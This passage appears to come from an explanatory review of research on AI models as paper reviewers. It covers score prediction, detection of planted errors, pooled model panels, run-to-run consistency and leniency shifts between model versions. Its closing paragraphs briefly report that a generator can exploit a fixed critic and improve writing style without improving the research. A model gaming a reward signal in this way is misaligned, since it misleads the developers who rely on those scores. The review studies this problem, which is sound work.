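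A fairer test would use a second committee's decisions. NeurIPS has twice sent some of its papers to two committees, so a researcher could check whether the first committee's scores or an AI reviewer's scores better predict the second committee's decisions, which neither set of scores would have influenced. The two committees might still share a bias.

*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) gave GPT-4o three sentences of instructions and had it score papers from two 2024 finance meetings, then checked which papers the three leading finance journals had published within two years. After adjusting for the authors' reputations, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 44% higher chance of publication.

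GPT-4o rated papers on correctness, exposition, originality and significance, but only its ratings of the first two helped predict publication. Giving it a referee guide with instructions to weigh a paper's importance didn't help. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a critic of ideas, which has to rely mostly on originality and significance. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and newer ones may do better.

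Newer models predict conference decisions better. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Gemini 4 Argon's ratings ranked an accepted ICLR 2026 paper above a rejected one 84% of the time, and its percentile estimates did so 92% of the time. Both figures are higher than the 82% that Baumann and colleagues found for human scores, but they come from only 40 papers, selected to include both clear and close decisions.

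Memory may also help models on papers whose decisions are public. Claude Opus 5.5 named the first author of 27 ICLR 2026 papers from their titles alone and made no mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the decided papers that it said it recognised, when about five acceptances would have been expected. The study excluded papers that a model said it recognised, but training may influence a model's verdicts on other papers too. To avoid this problem, the study registered predictions for ICLR 2027 before the conference's decisions, which are due on 16 December 2026.

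### Finding planted errors

Planting errors in papers lets researchers test error detection without relying on reviewers' opinions, because they know which errors they added. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun and colleagues (2026) added one methodological or statistical flaw to each of 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 journals, including Nature, Science and Cell. Of the four current models tested, the worst found 17.0% of the flaws and the best found 60.5%.

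The models also reviewed the original articles, and 75.6% of these reviews recommended major revision or rejection. Hamroun and colleagues treat this as a sign of poor judgement, since the articles had already passed journal review. That goes a little far, because a published article can still have serious weaknesses. The differences between the models are a more serious problem. One recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles and another did so for every article, so that verdict gives no information about any particular article, even if the comments are well written.

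In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test from 257 papers published at five AI conferences. They first had GPT-4.1 pick sentences at random and rewrite the surrounding text to create a contradiction. Some of these contradictions undermined a paper's main claim while others changed a trivial detail, so it made little sense to count them equally.

The team therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro map each paper as a network of claims, evidence, methods and other elements. An element's distance from the nearest main claim indicates how serious an error there would be. For an invented paper on skipping easy pictures, the map might look like this:

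| Distance | Element | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Skipping easy pictures cuts training time by 38% | Skipping them makes training slower |
| 1 | A table shows training times for both methods | The text reports the two times the wrong way round |
| 2 | Both methods train on the same pictures | The two methods train on different pictures |

The team made one altered copy of the paper for each distance, for a total of 1,164 copies. The AI reviewers they tested were more likely to find contradictions close to the main claim, so the distances seem to reflect how noticeable an error is.

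OpenAI's o3 checked whether each review identified the contradiction. On unaltered papers, it correctly answered "no" 99.9% of the time, but it recognised only 86.8% of the correct detections by the team's own system. The benchmark therefore slightly understates how many contradictions reviewers find. A system that found 60% of them would score about 52% (0.6 × 0.868).

Artificial errors may also be easier to find than real ones. People who checked 50 of the contradictions thought 34% didn't fit with the neighbouring sentences and 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. An AI reviewer could notice an awkward transition without understanding why the claim was wrong.

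The opposite problem is an error that nobody could find. If a researcher changed a speedup from 38% to 48% throughout a paper, including its tables, nothing in the text would contradict the new figure. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* reports that earlier tests often did not keep the contradictory evidence in the manuscript, which makes their detection rates hard to interpret. The researchers confirmed that all 145 errors in its own test were detectable.

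Combining several models helps much more with finding errors than with scoring. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 of them and the worst found 30, but together the systems found 93. A panel finds an error if any one of its members does. If each of *n* systems finds an error with probability *p*, and their misses are independent, the panel finds it with probability

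$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

Three systems that each find 30% of the errors would together find 66%. But when a panel of eight models averages its scores and only one model detects a fatal error, the average falls by only an eighth as much as that model's score.

This works even if the misses aren't completely independent. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compared which planted errors six systems found in astrophysics papers. Two systems that find 80% and 91% of the numerical errors would both find or both miss about 75% of them by chance, so the study used a correlation that accounts for chance agreement. The correlations between pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, low enough that one system finds many errors that another misses.

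Litvak's combined systems missed 7% of the planted errors, while the eight models in the study by Wei and colleagues missed at least a third of the weaknesses that people had raised. One reason may be that omissions are harder to notice, because a reviewer has to know what the paper should have contained. All seven errors that Litvak's systems missed were omissions, where he had deleted information from the paper. Human reviewers often complain about omissions, such as a missing comparison with an older method.

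Pooling reviews also pools their false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. *CMU Paper Reviewer* gives an idea of the trade-off. The page compares three public systems on 78 papers and reports how many points each made per paper and what share of them held up. Multiplying the two gives rough numbers of good and bad points:

| System | Points per paper | Precision | Good points | Bad points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
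| CMU Paper Reviewer | 4.7 | 95.5% | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 11.1 | 59.8% | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| OpenAIReview | 18.6 | 57.6% | 10.7 | 7.9 |

The developers of the first system also built the benchmark, so the benchmark may favour it. The best choice also depends on the use. An author may not mind reading eight bad points to get eleven good ones, but a critic that lowers an idea's score for each complaint would underrate good ideas because of flaws they don't have.

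Most critics trained on reviews would probably do poorly on planted errors, as they did in the ProReviewer test. But training on reviews doesn't have to make a critic superficial. Teo and colleagues describe Reviewer2, which uses one fine-tuned model to write questions about particular aspects of a paper and another to write a review that answers them. In *PRISM*, Reviewer2 identified 64% of critical flaws and 47% of minor ones, compared with 31% and 25% for the human baseline. DeepReview made fewer but more precise criticisms. The systems invented some flaws, all minor.

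### The same paper twice

A critic's score is of little use if it changes a lot from one run to the next. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study in which Zongrui Yang's team had AI models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. The steadiest model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for only about a third. Even so, the ten scores stayed within one point of each other for at least 91.5% of the papers.

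Requiring all ten scores to be identical is strict, because most pairs of runs can match even when one score differs. Ten runs form 45 pairs. If nine runs give a paper a 6 and one gives it a 7, 36 pairs match. If the runs split five to five, 20 match. Assuming that no paper received more than two different scores, any two of GPT-6 Sol's runs would match between 76% and 91% of the time. Human reviewers agree far less often. *DeepInstructor* (2026) compared 112,001 pairs of ICLR reviews, with both reviews in each pair covering the same paper, and found that the scores matched in 33.9% of pairs and differed by at least four points in 19.7%.

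That comparison favors the models because it sets two runs of the same model against two different human reviewers. The human equivalent of a second run would be one reviewer judging the same paper again after forgetting it.

A model can also be very consistent without distinguishing between papers. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each rated 23 of 24 ICLR 2027 submissions a 2 on a scale from 1 to 4. Across all twenty models, 473 of 475 reviews gave a 2 or a 3, compared with 60 of 72 human reviews. Award-winning papers did little better. Of the 12 that four leading models all reviewed, six received a 1 or a 2 from all four. A developer who used these ratings for best-of-n selection would mostly be choosing between candidates with the same score.

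Averaging several runs reduces the noise but leaves the errors that the runs share. Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, rate 11,513 abstracts three times. The ratings from any two runs had a rank correlation of only 0.363, and the average of all three had a correlation of 0.204 with the human scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the three-run average has a reliability of 0.63, so averaging more runs could raise the correlation with human scores to at most about 0.26 (0.204 divided by the square root of 0.63). A single run would have a correlation of about 0.16. Averaging also did not correct the model's leniency. When they treated every rating of 6 or more as an acceptance, agreement with the real decisions stayed close to chance however many runs they averaged.

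Replacing a model with a newer version can change its verdicts much more than running it again. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* found that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave 82% of the study's main sample a 3 or a 4, the ratings that favour acceptance. Opus 5.5, released in September, did so for 12%, and human reviewers for 31%. On 183 randomly chosen submissions, the share fell by 52 percentage points between the two versions, and no paper moved up. The gap widened when the models were told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, with Opus 4.6 favouring 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 still favouring 12%.

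Part of the change comes from the criticism itself. The study removed the scores from both versions' reviews and asked models to rate the papers from the remaining text. Replacing the older version's criticism with the newer version's lowered the share of favourable ratings by 35 percentage points. The newer version listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older one. Another model checked these weaknesses against the papers and found support for 83% of the newer version's and 87% of the older version's, so most of the additional complaints seem to have been justified. A more thorough reviewer finds more faults in every paper, so it gives lower scores to papers of the same quality.

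Other models have been far too lenient. The AI reviewers that Baumann and colleagues tested gave average scores of 7.3 (GPT) and 6.1 (Claude), while the human average was 4.3. Verma had six OpenAI models review 137 papers from a 2017 language-processing conference that accepted less than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly all the papers, and o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds. The conference's acceptance rate may not be the right comparison, because its public papers came from volunteers and may have been better than average, but accepting nearly all of them is still hard to defend.

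These shifts affect filtering by a fixed score more than ranking. Opus 4.6 and 5.5 ranked 57 papers in a fairly similar order, with a correlation of 0.73, so best-of-n selection would often favour similar papers under either version. But a filter that kept everything rated 3 or above would go from keeping most papers to discarding most of them. Developers who train their own critic, or use one with open weights, can avoid these shifts by keeping the same version. However, the experiments on over-optimisation showed that a generator can exploit a critic that never changes.

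How a developer asks for a score also matters. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), most of the language models typically produced no reasoning when asked for only a rating at a low-effort setting. Some critics are designed to output only a number, without written reasoning. Running them on thousands of ideas takes little compute, but they leave no argument to check.

Baumann and colleagues found that changing the presentation but not the science can raise AI reviewers' scores. *Style over Substance?* points out that an AI reviewer can have such a bias and still agree well with human scores. Clear writing and careful research may often go together in ordinary submissions, so a critic that rewards the writing can still match human reviewers. A generator trained on that critic's scores can improve the writing without improving the research.
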